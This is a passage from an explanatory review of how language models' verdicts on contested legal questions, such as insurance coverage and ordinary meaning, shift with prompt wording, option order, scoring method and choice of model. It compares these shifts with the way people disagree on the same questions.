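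In a further experiment, forcing the distance between the two prompts' states to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to wording. This is the strongest part of the evidence, although the result is close to guaranteed because later layers then have little information to distinguish the prompts. The upper limit is less informative because a high limit allows a large difference but doesn't cause one, and the approximation behind it becomes doubtful as the states move apart.

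The drift is also not obviously a fault. A model that predicts text has to keep track of phrasing, because a formal question and a casual one usually have different continuations. But it may not discard those differences before it reaches the verdict. None of the models in the study had more than four billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones do this better.

Prompts that don't make the task clear add to the sensitivity. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with prompts that gave explicit instructions and listed the permitted labels. A minimal prompt might present a film review without asking the model to judge its sentiment, so the model may continue the review instead. Researchers can still get a verdict by checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable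 next token, but if both probabilities are tiny, the comparison is close to arbitrary.

The study tested ten prompts with clear instructions and ten with minimal ones on ten models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the spread in accuracy averaged 2–3% with clear instructions and 20–30% with minimal ones. But clear instructions lowered every model's accuracy on a dataset of news articles to sort by topic. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt was the most reliable remedy.

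The insurance experiment had clear questions and a short list of permitted answers, so vague instructions don't obviously explain its results. But its smaller models showed the same symptom. The untuned one-billion-parameter Llama gave "covered" a higher probability than "not covered" in all 138 scenarios, but never a probability above 0.29. "Not covered" was even less likely, so at least 42% of the probability always went to tokens that were neither verdict.

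Contested questions are also vague in a way that better instructions cannot fix without changing the question. A prompt can state the task and the answer format but still leave open whether landscaping includes every alteration to a garden or only work with plants. Specifying one of those meanings would probably make the model's answers more consistent, but the model would then be applying a definition the user chose.

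### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have mistaken a problem with their scoring for a problem with the models. Automatic scoring often looks for an answer in one exact format or compares the probabilities of the option letters. If one prompt leads a model to reply "B" and another leads it to write out the text of option B, a rigid scoring program may mark the second reply wrong, which changes the measured accuracy even though the model gave the same answer both times.

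"Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs" tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions. It scored the replies with the usual methods and then again with another language model, which compared the meaning of each reply with the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to about half a percentage point when a model judged the replies. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

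Individual answers still varied with the template when they were scored by meaning. The researchers also had people mark 600 replies from each of six combinations of model and question set, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

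Average accuracy can hide these changes because they cancel out. If a new wording turns five of a model's right answers wrong and five of its wrong answers right, its accuracy stays the same. Average accuracy may be good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but it is of little use to someone with one question, such as whether John is covered.

The scoring objection applies more to some of the results above than to others. Pecher and colleagues scored answers by comparing label probabilities or searching for exact labels, so a good deal of their 20–30% spread for minimal prompts probably comes from the scoring method. Purushothama and colleagues also worked from token probabilities, as did Choi. But Choi found sensitivity with several ways of processing the output, so it is harder to attribute that sensitivity to any one of them.

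The objection is most serious for the small untuned models in the insurance experiment, which often put much of their probability on tokens other than the two verdicts. Purushothama and colleagues checked their method against verdicts they extracted by hand from the written replies, and concluded that the token probabilities were more robust. They also read all 1,242 replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama and found only 14 that might have stated a verdict without choosing one of the lettered options. GPT-4's probabilities for a verdict ranged from 0 to 1, so in at least some scenarios it put nearly all its probability on a recognised answer. Its flips are therefore hard to dismiss as failures to find the verdict in the reply.

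The objection also doesn't apply when people read the whole answer, as Newsom did when he asked chatbots about the trampoline. Contested questions raise another scoring problem, though. They have no correct answer to compare replies with, so someone has to decide in advance whether a reply such as Bard's "it depends" counts as "yes", "no" or neither.

### Whether reasoning models do better

GPT-5 appears to answer the insurance questions more consistently. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested it with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. Their scenarios were based on the same materials, but they used fewer forms of the question. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, although its answers still did not correlate well with people's.

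A likely reason is that a model with room to reason can first restate an awkward question in plain terms, for example by working out that disagreeing with "John is not covered" means saying that John is covered. This would remove errors that come from misreading the question. The model would still have to decide whether a trampoline is landscaping, and a change of wording could still steer its reasoning towards one definition or another.

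Other evidence is less encouraging about reasoning in general. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning and found them "heavily influenced by logically irrelevant aspects", including the reasoning models. Over 196,000 evaluations, the models labelled less than 70% correctly. The open-weight reasoning models did worse than some moderately sized models without reasoning. These tasks had right answers, so they measured errors, whereas the insurance experiment measured consistency on disputed cases. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps a model understand the form of a question more than it helps it ignore irrelevant content.

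### When two wordings ask the same thing

A flip counts as prompt sensitivity only if the two wordings are equivalent, and equivalence is harder to establish than it looks. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that models answering legal multiple-choice questions are sensitive to superficial formatting. One of the paper's changes replaces the option letters with Roman numerals, which clearly doesn't change the question. Another asks for all the incorrect options instead of the correct one, and a third deletes the question and leaves only the options. The last two are useful for studying how a model reaches its answers, but a different result under them is not a flip, because the task has changed.

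Some of the nine insurance questions are not fully equivalent in ordinary English, because the same answer can mean different things. A plain "no" in reply to "Is John not covered?" can mean "No, he isn't" or "No, that's wrong, he is". The scoring allows only the second reading, so a model that had learned the first from ordinary conversation would appear to change its verdict when it hadn't.

Agreement questions cause a subtler problem in borderline cases. Someone who thinks the trampoline could go either way might reasonably refuse to agree that John is covered and also refuse to agree that he is not. Those two "no" replies express one coherent opinion, but the scoring turns them into opposite verdicts. The people who originally judged these scenarios could answer "can't decide", whereas the models' replies had to count as "covered" or "not covered". Some of the measured inconsistency may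 therefore be indecision that the scoring could not record. Indecision is unlikely to explain most of the inconsistency, since nearly every scenario would have to be borderline for nearly every model, and it would not explain why a model would reply "covered" to all 138.

Free paraphrases are more likely to change the question. In the sculptor's bathtub scenario, the paint seeps through the floor, and the policy covers a sudden flow of water. A paraphrase might well replace "seep" with "pour". That hardly alters the story, but it gives a reader slightly more reason to say that the policy applies, because pouring is closer to a sudden flow. Claude 3.5 reworded both the facts and the disputed terms in Choi's scenarios, so some of the spread he measured may reflect such changes. Purushothama and colleagues note that his paraphrases sometimes changed the wording more substantially than theirs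 did.

Even the most natural rewording of the trampoline question, from "Is this landscaping?" to "Is John covered?", can shift the focus from a word to the consequences of applying it. A reader might think that the work is not quite landscaping but that an insurer who sold a policy to a landscaper should still pay. The two answers can also differ for other reasons, as in Snell's own case, which he lost because of what he had written on his application.

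How much an answer should change with the wording also depends on the task. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) examined how often small edits to a text change its correct label. Judging whether one sentence follows from another was more sensitive to edits than judging whether a film review is positive, even when people supplied the labels. One changed word can break an inference, while a review usually contains several clues to its tone. Applying a contract term is more like the inference task, so a high rate of changed verdicts is evidence of a defect only if someone has checked that the edits preserve the correct answer.

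One way to check whether a rewording is harmless is to identify what the category depends on. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) includes a prompt that makes GPT-5.2 list the elements of a statute and match each one to the facts of the case. A rewording is then harmless if it changes none of the matched facts. This method suits statutes with defined elements, but it helps less with a category like "landscaping", where people disagree about what the elements are.

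Another check is to give both wordings to people who do not know the models' answers. If "pour" makes people more willing to say that the sculptor is covered, the models' verdicts should move in that direction too, and the flip is legitimate. If people answer both versions alike while one model moves towards "covered" and another moves away from it, a shared change of meaning is a poor explanation for the shifts. Clear cases provide another test. A small difference in meaning should not reverse the verdict on a hedge that a landscaper has just planted, so a wording that reverses it has probably confused the model.

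No check can guarantee that two wordings are perfectly equivalent, and the check must be stricter as the margin shrinks. When the margin is close to zero, a synonym that differs only slightly in meaning can reverse the verdict. The model has then responded correctly to a distinction that the person asking never meant to draw, but its verdict is no safer to rely on, because the person who typed "seep" was describing a leak and had no idea that the choice of verb would decide the claim.

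## Different verdicts from reordered options and different models

An order effect is a change of verdict caused by an option's position or letter rather than its content. For example, two forms of the nine insurance questions differed only in which lettered option came first, and the models gave minority verdicts more often when "covered" was option A. Switching models is a bigger change because each model has its own margin on each question. However, models that share a preference for the first option can agree with each other for a reason unrelated to the question.

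### How position changes the margin

Suppose a model leans slightly towards "covered" in the trampoline case and also tends to pick whichever option comes first. Let the substantive margin s be 0.3 and the position bias b be 1. The margin for "covered" is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 when it comes first, so it wins, and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 when it comes second, so it loses. The two margins average 0.3 because the bias cancels out. The table also includes the clear case from the earlier examples, with the probability of "covered" at temperature 1 in brackets.

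| Order | Borderline case (s = 0.3) | Clear case (s = 2.94) |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered" first | 1.3 (79%) | 3.94 (98%) |
| "Covered" second | −0.7 (33%) | 1.94 (87%) |
| Average margin | 0.3 (57%) | 2.94 (95%) |

Swapping the options reverses the favoured verdict only when b is larger than s in absolute value. As with wording, repeating the question in a single order at temperature 0 would not reveal the problem.

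Averaging the margins cancels the bias, but averaging the probabilities does not. If s were 2 and b were 4, the two margins would be 6 and −2, and the probabilities 99.8% and 12%. The probabilities average 56%, which looks like a near tie, while the average margin of 2 corresponds to 88%. Opposite answers in the two orders suggest that the bias outweighed the substance, but a reader who sees only the verdicts can't tell which answer the substance favored.

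If the first option is always labeled "A", b also combines a preference for the first position with a preference for the letter. Listing option B above option A separates them. Labels do have an effect of their own. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in which eight models had to choose between "Response A" and "Response B". They chose B about 61% of the time. Small changes to the labels or phrasing could move that figure by 5 to 10 percentage points, and abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference without always removing it.

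### When the simple sum fails

Two orders can't test whether the sum is correct, because it fits any two margins exactly, with s as their average and b as half their difference. Suppose first place is worth 1 to "covered" but only 0.2 to "not covered". If s is 0.3, the margins are 1.3 and 0.1, and their average is 0.7. Averaging has then removed only 60% of the distortion in the first order, and this can't be detected from the two margins alone.

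A model's b is not fixed either. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer in an open reply, but towards the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. Order mostly had little effect on the other models in that study. GPT-4o mini favoured different positions in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first of two responses on 21 of 29 questions, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared article summaries, it leaned towards the second.

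*BayesJudge* estimated a position term for each model, which plays the same role as b. A negative value means the model favours the second position, and the estimates were about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the 908 pairs of summaries that the study counted as biased for Haiku, the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. Such an estimate is useful for the task that produced it, but subtracting it from the margin on a question about landscaping would be guesswork.

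When a model reasons before it answers, there is also no single margin to use in the sum. The order of the options may affect which one the model discusses first, and therefore which definition it adopts. Comparing the orders then requires many runs of each, because a single run per order can't separate the effect of position from ordinary sampling variance.

### From multiple-choice tests to model judges

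Researchers first studied order effects in multiple-choice tests. *Stance Drift* (2026) credits two 2024 studies, by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka and by Zheng and colleagues, with showing that the order of the answers can significantly influence a model's choice. *Hearing the Order* (2025) summarizes this early work as finding that both the order and the identifiers, such as letters, could change accuracy significantly, and that averaging a model's predictions over different orders reduced the effect. The number of possible orders grows from two with two options to 120 with five, so averaging over all of them quickly comes to require many model runs.

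Much of the later evidence concerns model judges, which read two answers to a question and pick the better one. This task has the same form as a two-way classification question, and a flip occurs when the judge picks a different answer after the two trade places. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites flip rates of 25% to 50% from earlier studies. Its own tests of 21 models in spring 2026 found lower rates. Among the 16 models measured for flips, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench, where people had marked the answer they preferred, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels reflect objective correctness.

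The increase was steep for some models, including Llama 3.3 (from 7.7% to 25.3%) and GPT-4o mini (from 12.7% to 38.0%). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead flipped less on the harder set. The sum is consistent with both patterns, because a question that is hard for one model may still leave another with a wide margin.

Two further results fit this explanation. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the JudgeBench pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the two answers swapped places. On the pairs where the verdict flipped, their verdict in the original order matched only 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), swapping the positions of two models of clearly different strength never changed which one won overall in ten reruns with each of two judges, though individual verdicts varied.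 The study did not swap closely matched pairs at scale, where one would expect order to matter most.

Norman and colleagues also found that repeating a question can make a biased judge look dependable. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.992 for self-agreement when it judged the same pairs again, the highest value in the study. It also had the largest position bias, with the share of verdicts going to the first position 19 percentage points away from an even split.

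Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated the effect of answer order from chance more carefully. They gave seven language models 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and sent every original prompt twice before swapping the answers. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed after the swap. For the two models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the swap changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than the repeat did. For the five models from 2026, the difference was at most six.

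The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They are much cheaper than ordinary language models and suit classification questions because the user supplies a fixed list of options. All eight had a position bias despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order, and the worst changed 24 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 2026 language models that hardly reacted to order. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell whether the bias returned because of the additional training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation.

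Their probabilities can be used to test directly whether small influences decide close calls. Across most of the irrelevant cues in the study, including the swap, 30% of verdicts flipped when the typed model had originally given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with only 3% when the probability was above 0.9. The exceptions were an emotional rewrite of an answer and a fake citation on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

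Most of this work asks models to compare two pieces of writing, whereas a contested classification question asks them to choose between two labels for one case. Comparing the options directly may itself make the task harder. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that polished but wrong answers misled model judges more easily when they saw both answers together than when they scored each one separately. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 78% with separate scores and 68% with direct comparison. On ordinary pairs, direct comparison worked better for most of the models, so scoring the options separately does not always help.

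Padolsey reports that models reclassified the same ambiguous item nearly every time the prompt template or the order of the categories changed, but this result doesn't separate the effect of order from that of the template. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gives a cleaner measure of order from a survey question about attention to politics. Reversing the answers lowered the share choosing one particular answer by about 4.4 percentage points among people, 10.6 for a Mistral model and 0.3 for an OpenAI model. People therefore show order effects too, and some models show smaller ones than people do.

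### Swapping two parties' arguments

Courts hear one side before the other, so an order effect could favour one party. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested for this effect using 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both parties. Other models then received the facts, the central legal issue and one argument for each side, and were told to decide the case as a court in the relevant country would. The study covered 20 configurations of these judging models, including large and small models with different amounts of reasoning.

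In the main experiment, Suttle and Lillis put the two arguments in random order and measured how often the stronger advocate in each pair won. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. A rate near 50% would be ambiguous, because the judge could be relying on its own analysis of the case or always siding with whichever party comes first. They therefore ran further trials, some varying the order of the parties and others using only one advocate. These trials provided evidence that some models that seemed hard to persuade may have been failing to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

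These cases are closer to contested classification questions than the judge benchmarks are, because capable judges had defended both outcomes. But fifteen cases is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they were hard.

### The Famiglio prenuptial agreement

The prenuptial dispute described earlier, *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, shows what can happen when the model, the phrasing and the order all change. Arbel and Hoffman used the case to demonstrate how a court might consult a language model. They gave the agreement to davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and asked which of the two divorce filings counted. They looked at the probabilities for the word before "filing" rather than at a finished reply. "Second" had 94.72% and "first" had 0.68%, odds of about 139 to 1. They suggested that courts could use such figures to get a better sense of the relevant probabilities, but warned against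 taking the numbers literally.

OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. Grimmelman and colleagues repeated the experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, and kept everything else the same. The new model favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1. The margin went from about 4.9 in favour of the second filing (odds of 139 to 1) to at least 0.7 in favour of the first. The original margin would count as a clear case by the standards used so far, yet a routine replacement of the model reversed the verdict. A wide margin protects a verdict from small changes to the prompt, but it can't be used to predict what a different model would answer.

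The odds also depended on how the reply began. GPT-3.5 favoured the first filing after "the" and the second after "the date of the". It started with "The date" in only about 11% of replies, so a person who asked once would probably not see the phrasing that led to the other verdict. The original 94.72% also depended on phrasing, because it measured how well a word fitted one particular sentence.

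Arbel and Hoffman had proposed using a multiple-choice question to avoid such problems. When Grimmelman and colleagues tried it, GPT-3.5 chose option A almost regardless of which filing date it stood for. They then tested every version of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 that was still available. Nearly all of them preferred A, and most still did when the two dates were swapped. In the sum, b was so much larger than s that the question hardly affected the answer. Their explanation is that when both options are reasonable, their meaning is of little use in predicting which one comes next, so features such as formatting and order have more influence.

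GPT-4 and GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to order, but they often wrote a few non-committal sentences instead of choosing. They avoided a direct answer about 80% of the time with "Mark" and "Jennie" as the spouses' names in one pair of roles, and about 50% of the time with the names exchanged. A user who counted only direct answers would have had more than twice as many after the exchange, though this is not quite a flip in the verdict.

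### What agreement between models is worth

Arbel and Hoffman recommend that judges check one model's answer against another's. If the models disagree, as the two OpenAI models did about the Famiglio agreement, the judge learns that the verdict depends on the choice of model, but not which model to trust. For a factual question, the judge could compare the models' records on similar questions with known answers. No such record exists for a contested question, and a model's reading of a prenuptial agreement isn't more authoritative just because the model is newer.

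Agreement between models is easier to misread. A lawyer who consulted several versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 would have found nearly all of them in favour of whichever filing was listed as option A. Two opposing lawyers could each have listed their preferred filing as option A and truthfully said that models from two rival companies supported them.

Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three models matches ordinary usage 60% of the time on a two-way question. If their mistakes are independent, a unanimous verdict matches ordinary usage in 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 77%, of cases. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 60%, the same as for one model. If all three always choose option A, randomizing the order of the options lowers the figure to 50%.

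Current models seem to share weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts flipped both typed decision models and the 2026 language models. The correlation between the two groups was 0.95, and the prompt accounted for about 40% of the variation in flips. They also cite a study of graded answers in which language models repeated about 96% of one typed model's most confident errors. Some of this overlap may be legitimate, because a rewritten answer that flips every judge may actually be worse. Only human ratings of the same answers could settle that.

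In the experiment with the 500 split appeals, by contrast, different models were unstable on largely different questions. That experiment held the prompt constant, so the instability came from tiny numerical differences that tipped each model's own near-ties. Lukassen and colleagues changed the prompt, and models trained on similar text may well react similarly to a tone or a citation. If so, consulting several models helps average out random variation but does much less to reduce a bias they share. Since the 2026 language models hardly reacted to order, most of the overlap must concern other cues.

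Padolsey makes the same point about panels of models and adds that models from the same family tend to have similar biases, so checking a large model against a smaller one from its family is a weak test. Agreement is stronger evidence if it holds when each model also sees the options in reverse order, but this rules out only a shared bias toward an option's position.

### Whether newer models flip less

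Newer models are mostly less sensitive to the order of the options. With the same prompts and method, changed verdicts fell from 37 and 21 per 100 to at most six. Norman and colleagues expected three recent models with built-in reasoning to have position biases below 0.05 (a departure of five percentage points from an even split), but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, nearly twice that of GPT-4o, which was almost two years older. The researchers had switched the reasoning off to keep the comparison fair, so GPT-5.4 may do better in normal use.

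Newer models show less progress when the same prompt is repeated. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o changed 4% to 5% of their verdicts when given an identical prompt a second time. GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 2%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9%. For those two, repeating the prompt changed more verdicts than the swap changed beyond chance. Several of the models ran at default settings that users can't change, so the comparison reflects how the services behave as well as how the models differ.

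Even the best models are less consistent than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When credit for a family required correct answers on every repeat of every variant, those five averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

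Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The test also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, the top five models could solve every family when given several attempts, so they had the ability to answer correctly.

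These questions have right answers that people can see at a glance, so a changed answer is a mistake, and the result is only indirect evidence about contested questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little for a written dispute. Extra reasoning also helped much more with text than with pictures. A model that reads every word of a policy correctly on every run can still have a margin of 0.3 on whether a trampoline is landscaping, and better reading won't necessarily widen that margin.

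## Does the variation mirror how people disagree?

People also disagree about whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, so a model that answers "yes" in six runs out of ten might be reflecting that disagreement. Judge Newsom came close to this view in his separate opinion in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). If he is right, some of a model's instability is useful evidence of how people use words.

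### Newsom's survey analogy

Newsom asked Claude twice for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" and got slightly different answers. The first gave handcuffs, straps and restraining jackets as examples of devices, while the second gave only handcuffs. This worried him, because a printed dictionary doesn't change within seconds, and he wondered whether the model was accurately predicting ordinary usage at all. He then collected the thirty replies described earlier, ten each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using a new chat each time. The replies had the same substance, whereas wildly different ones would have lowered his confidence.

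Newsom compared this with the ideal way to find a phrase's ordinary meaning, a survey of every living speaker of American English. The respondents' answers would differ at the margins but share a common core, which he considers the ordinary meaning. Because models learn from real people's writing, he came to see a little variation in the models' answers as "a virtue rather than a vice".

The analogy fits because he asked for a definition, not a verdict on Deleon's conduct. Thirty people can define the phrase in thirty ways and still agree that tying someone up counts. Yes-or-no verdicts can't differ only in phrasing, so if they split 60/40, there is no common core to find. A shared definition doesn't settle the verdict either, because someone who accepts that restraint requires force or a barrier must still decide whether a pointed gun and a shop counter qualify.

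Grimmelmann and colleagues object that proponents haven't shown that the models' outputs measure ordinary meaning, and that their appeals to the size of the training data rest on faulty premises. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) thinks practical problems make widespread use of the method undesirable for now, but expects it to become more common anyway.

### What a 60/40 split can mean

Suppose a survey asks each person once whether the trampoline is landscaping, and 60% say yes. Very different populations could produce that result.

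| Population | "Yes" in a single survey | People who change their answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always say yes, 40% always say no | 60% | 0% |
| 40% always say yes, 20% always say no, 40% are undecided and answer at random | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone says yes with a probability of 60% | 60% | 48% |

In the first population all the variation is between people, and in the last it is all within them. If p_i is person i's probability of saying yes and p is the average, the total variation divides into two parts:

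p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

The left side is 0.24 in all three cases. The first term on the right measures how much each individual wavers, and the second measures how much individuals differ from one another. In the middle row, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.14.

Repeated runs of one model with one prompt share a single p_i. Ten thousand runs would estimate it precisely, but they would still be like asking one person the same question ten thousand times. Newsom's thirty replies are likewise comparable to repeated answers from three people.

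The best reply to this objection is that a model, unlike any single person, was trained on text by millions of people. If 60% of writers who discussed in-ground trampolines called them landscaping, a model trained to predict their next word should give that answer a probability of about 60%. But few people have written about that question. Purushothama and colleagues add that models probably draw more on what people say about language, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use it. Later training to make a model helpful can also change its probabilities without any change in public opinion.

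The split between a model's answers also depends on the sampling temperature. A 60/40 split at a temperature of 1 becomes 88/12 at 0.2, and at most one of these can match the split in public opinion.

A weaker version of his idea might survive these objections. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked people in two separate sessions whether various items belonged to everyday categories. People changed their answers mainly on borderline items, which were also the ones they disagreed about with each other. So when someone wavers on an item, that is a sign that people disagree about it. If the same is true of models, an unstable verdict could identify a disputed case even when the model's 60/40 split doesn't match the split in public opinion.

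The experiment with 500 split appeals gives little support to the weaker idea that instability identifies the questions people find hard. If it did, different models should be unstable on much the same questions, but the three models tested were unstable on largely different ones. The test isn't decisive, because every case had divided a panel of judges, leaving no easy cases for comparison.

### People and models given the same altered instructions

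Changing a question can also change people's answers. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open-weight models the same altered instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for labelling its emotion. Ten people answered for each combination of text and instructions. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for each task, so nobody could compare versions. Each model answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.6.

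Li and colleagues then measured how far the distribution of answers under each altered version was from the distribution under the original. A distance of zero would mean that the two were identical. These are some of the results for offensiveness:

| Change to the instructions | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Typo in a label | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 |
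| Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 |
| Finer or coarser set of labels | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because people's distributions come from ten answers and the models' come from 100. The smaller samples are much noisier, so people's distances are around 0.3 even when the change is trivial. Distances should be judged by how far they rise above that level. For people, reversing the labels adds almost nothing and changing the set of labels adds a little. For the models, both changes produce much larger distances than a new conjunction does.

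Still, eight of the 18 changes that Li and colleagues tested on people shifted their answers by a statistically significant amount. These included reversed labels in the offensiveness task and one version of the emotion task with typos in the labels. An instruction to be careful also shifted people's answers in the emotion task, though it hardly affected the models. Replacing the emotion labels with alternatives affected people most, raising their distance to 0.44, within the models' range of 0.35 to 0.48.

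New labels partly change the question, so people respond to them as well as models. A model that responds strongly to a typo or to the order of the labels is mostly not behaving as people do. Variation across wordings combines both kinds of response, and only the kind that people share could be informative about their opinions.

Giving more consistent answers didn't make a model more like people either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least sensitive to changed instructions, but its offensiveness ratings were further from people's than those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama (0.59 compared with 0.52 with the original instructions). On emotions, the two models were about equally close to people.

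### How closely a model's leaning follows the public's

Waldon and colleagues had already put the insurance scenarios to people in 2023, so models can be compared directly with public opinion. The 138 scenarios averaged about 30 answers each, and the majority answered "covered" in 84 of them. For each scenario, Purushothama and colleagues compared the proportion of people who answered "covered" with a model's probability for "covered" minus its probability for "not covered".

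GPT-4's probabilities matched people's answers most closely, with an R² of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line relationship with the model's probabilities accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52 on its best question form, and no other model exceeded 0.27. The fit depended heavily on the form of the question. With one negative wording, the tuned Llama's relationship with people's answers reversed, so fewer people chose "covered" when the model favoured it more.

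GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority's verdict in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". But Purushothama and colleagues got 83% by first using the human answers to find the best cutoff, which was −0.25 instead of zero. A scenario could therefore count as "covered" even when GPT-4 gave "not covered" a somewhat higher probability. A judge who has only the model's answer would not know to make that correction.

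*Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) reports similar figures from American court cases about ordinary or plain meaning. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can follow the consensus at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues say the same results show a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when.

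Neither result shows that the strength of a model's preference reflects how divided the public is. A model could always side with the majority and put 100% of its probability on that verdict, treating a 51% majority exactly like a 99% one. If the public's "yes" share were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, this model would still have an R² of 0.75. An R² of 0.60 could therefore come entirely from choosing the majority's side most of the time.

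The line that Purushothama and colleagues fitted also indicates that GPT-4 overstated the consensus. It predicts that about 82% of people answered "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", and that about 31% still did when GPT-4 put all its probability on "not covered". Waldon and colleagues found earlier that InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, also predicted too much consensus on these scenarios, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

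Some of the mismatch comes from the human data. With 30 answers, a scenario that divides the public evenly could easily produce from 10 to 20 votes for "covered", so even a perfect model would miss some of the recorded majorities. Sampling error can't explain the case of the sculptor's bathtub, where GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered" but only 17% of people chose it.

### Which prompts reproduce a survey

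Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, tested whether repeated runs can stand in for a sample of people. They used a famous legal puzzle about which objects a rule against vehicles in a park would cover. In a survey Kevin Tobia published in 2020, people said whether each of 25 objects was a vehicle. Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 the same question 100 times per object, at a temperature of 1 so that the share of "yes" answers would follow the model's own probabilities. They avoided GPT-4, then the more accurate model, because they feared it would suppress plausible minority answers.

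| Object | People who called it a vehicle | GPT-3.5 runs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 100% |
| Bicycle | 67% | 100% |
| Wheelchair | 51% | over 85% |
| Toy car | 30% | over 85% |
| Drone | 19% | over 85% |
| Crutches | 5% | 0% |

The model was right about the clear cases but missed most of the disagreement. It gave the same answer in all 100 runs for 14 of the 25 objects. One of these was the bicycle, which it always called a vehicle, although people split about two to one. On drones, it strongly favoured the minority's answer.

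Engel and McAdams tried three other prompts. One asked GPT-3.5 to define "vehicle" before it classified the object, which made the answers even more extreme. Another told the model about the survey and asked what percentage of participants had said yes. The model's estimates for a single object ranged from 0 to 100, so the averages were near the middle for almost every object.

The last prompt also asked about the survey but offered seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all", instead of asking for a number. This worked much better. The model's answers followed people's fairly well for objects that most people call vehicles, but it still overestimated the "yes" share for toy cars, drones and roller skates. Its answers did not differ significantly from the survey (p = 0.28), whereas they had for each of the first three prompts (p = 0.0054, 0.0018 and 0.0019).

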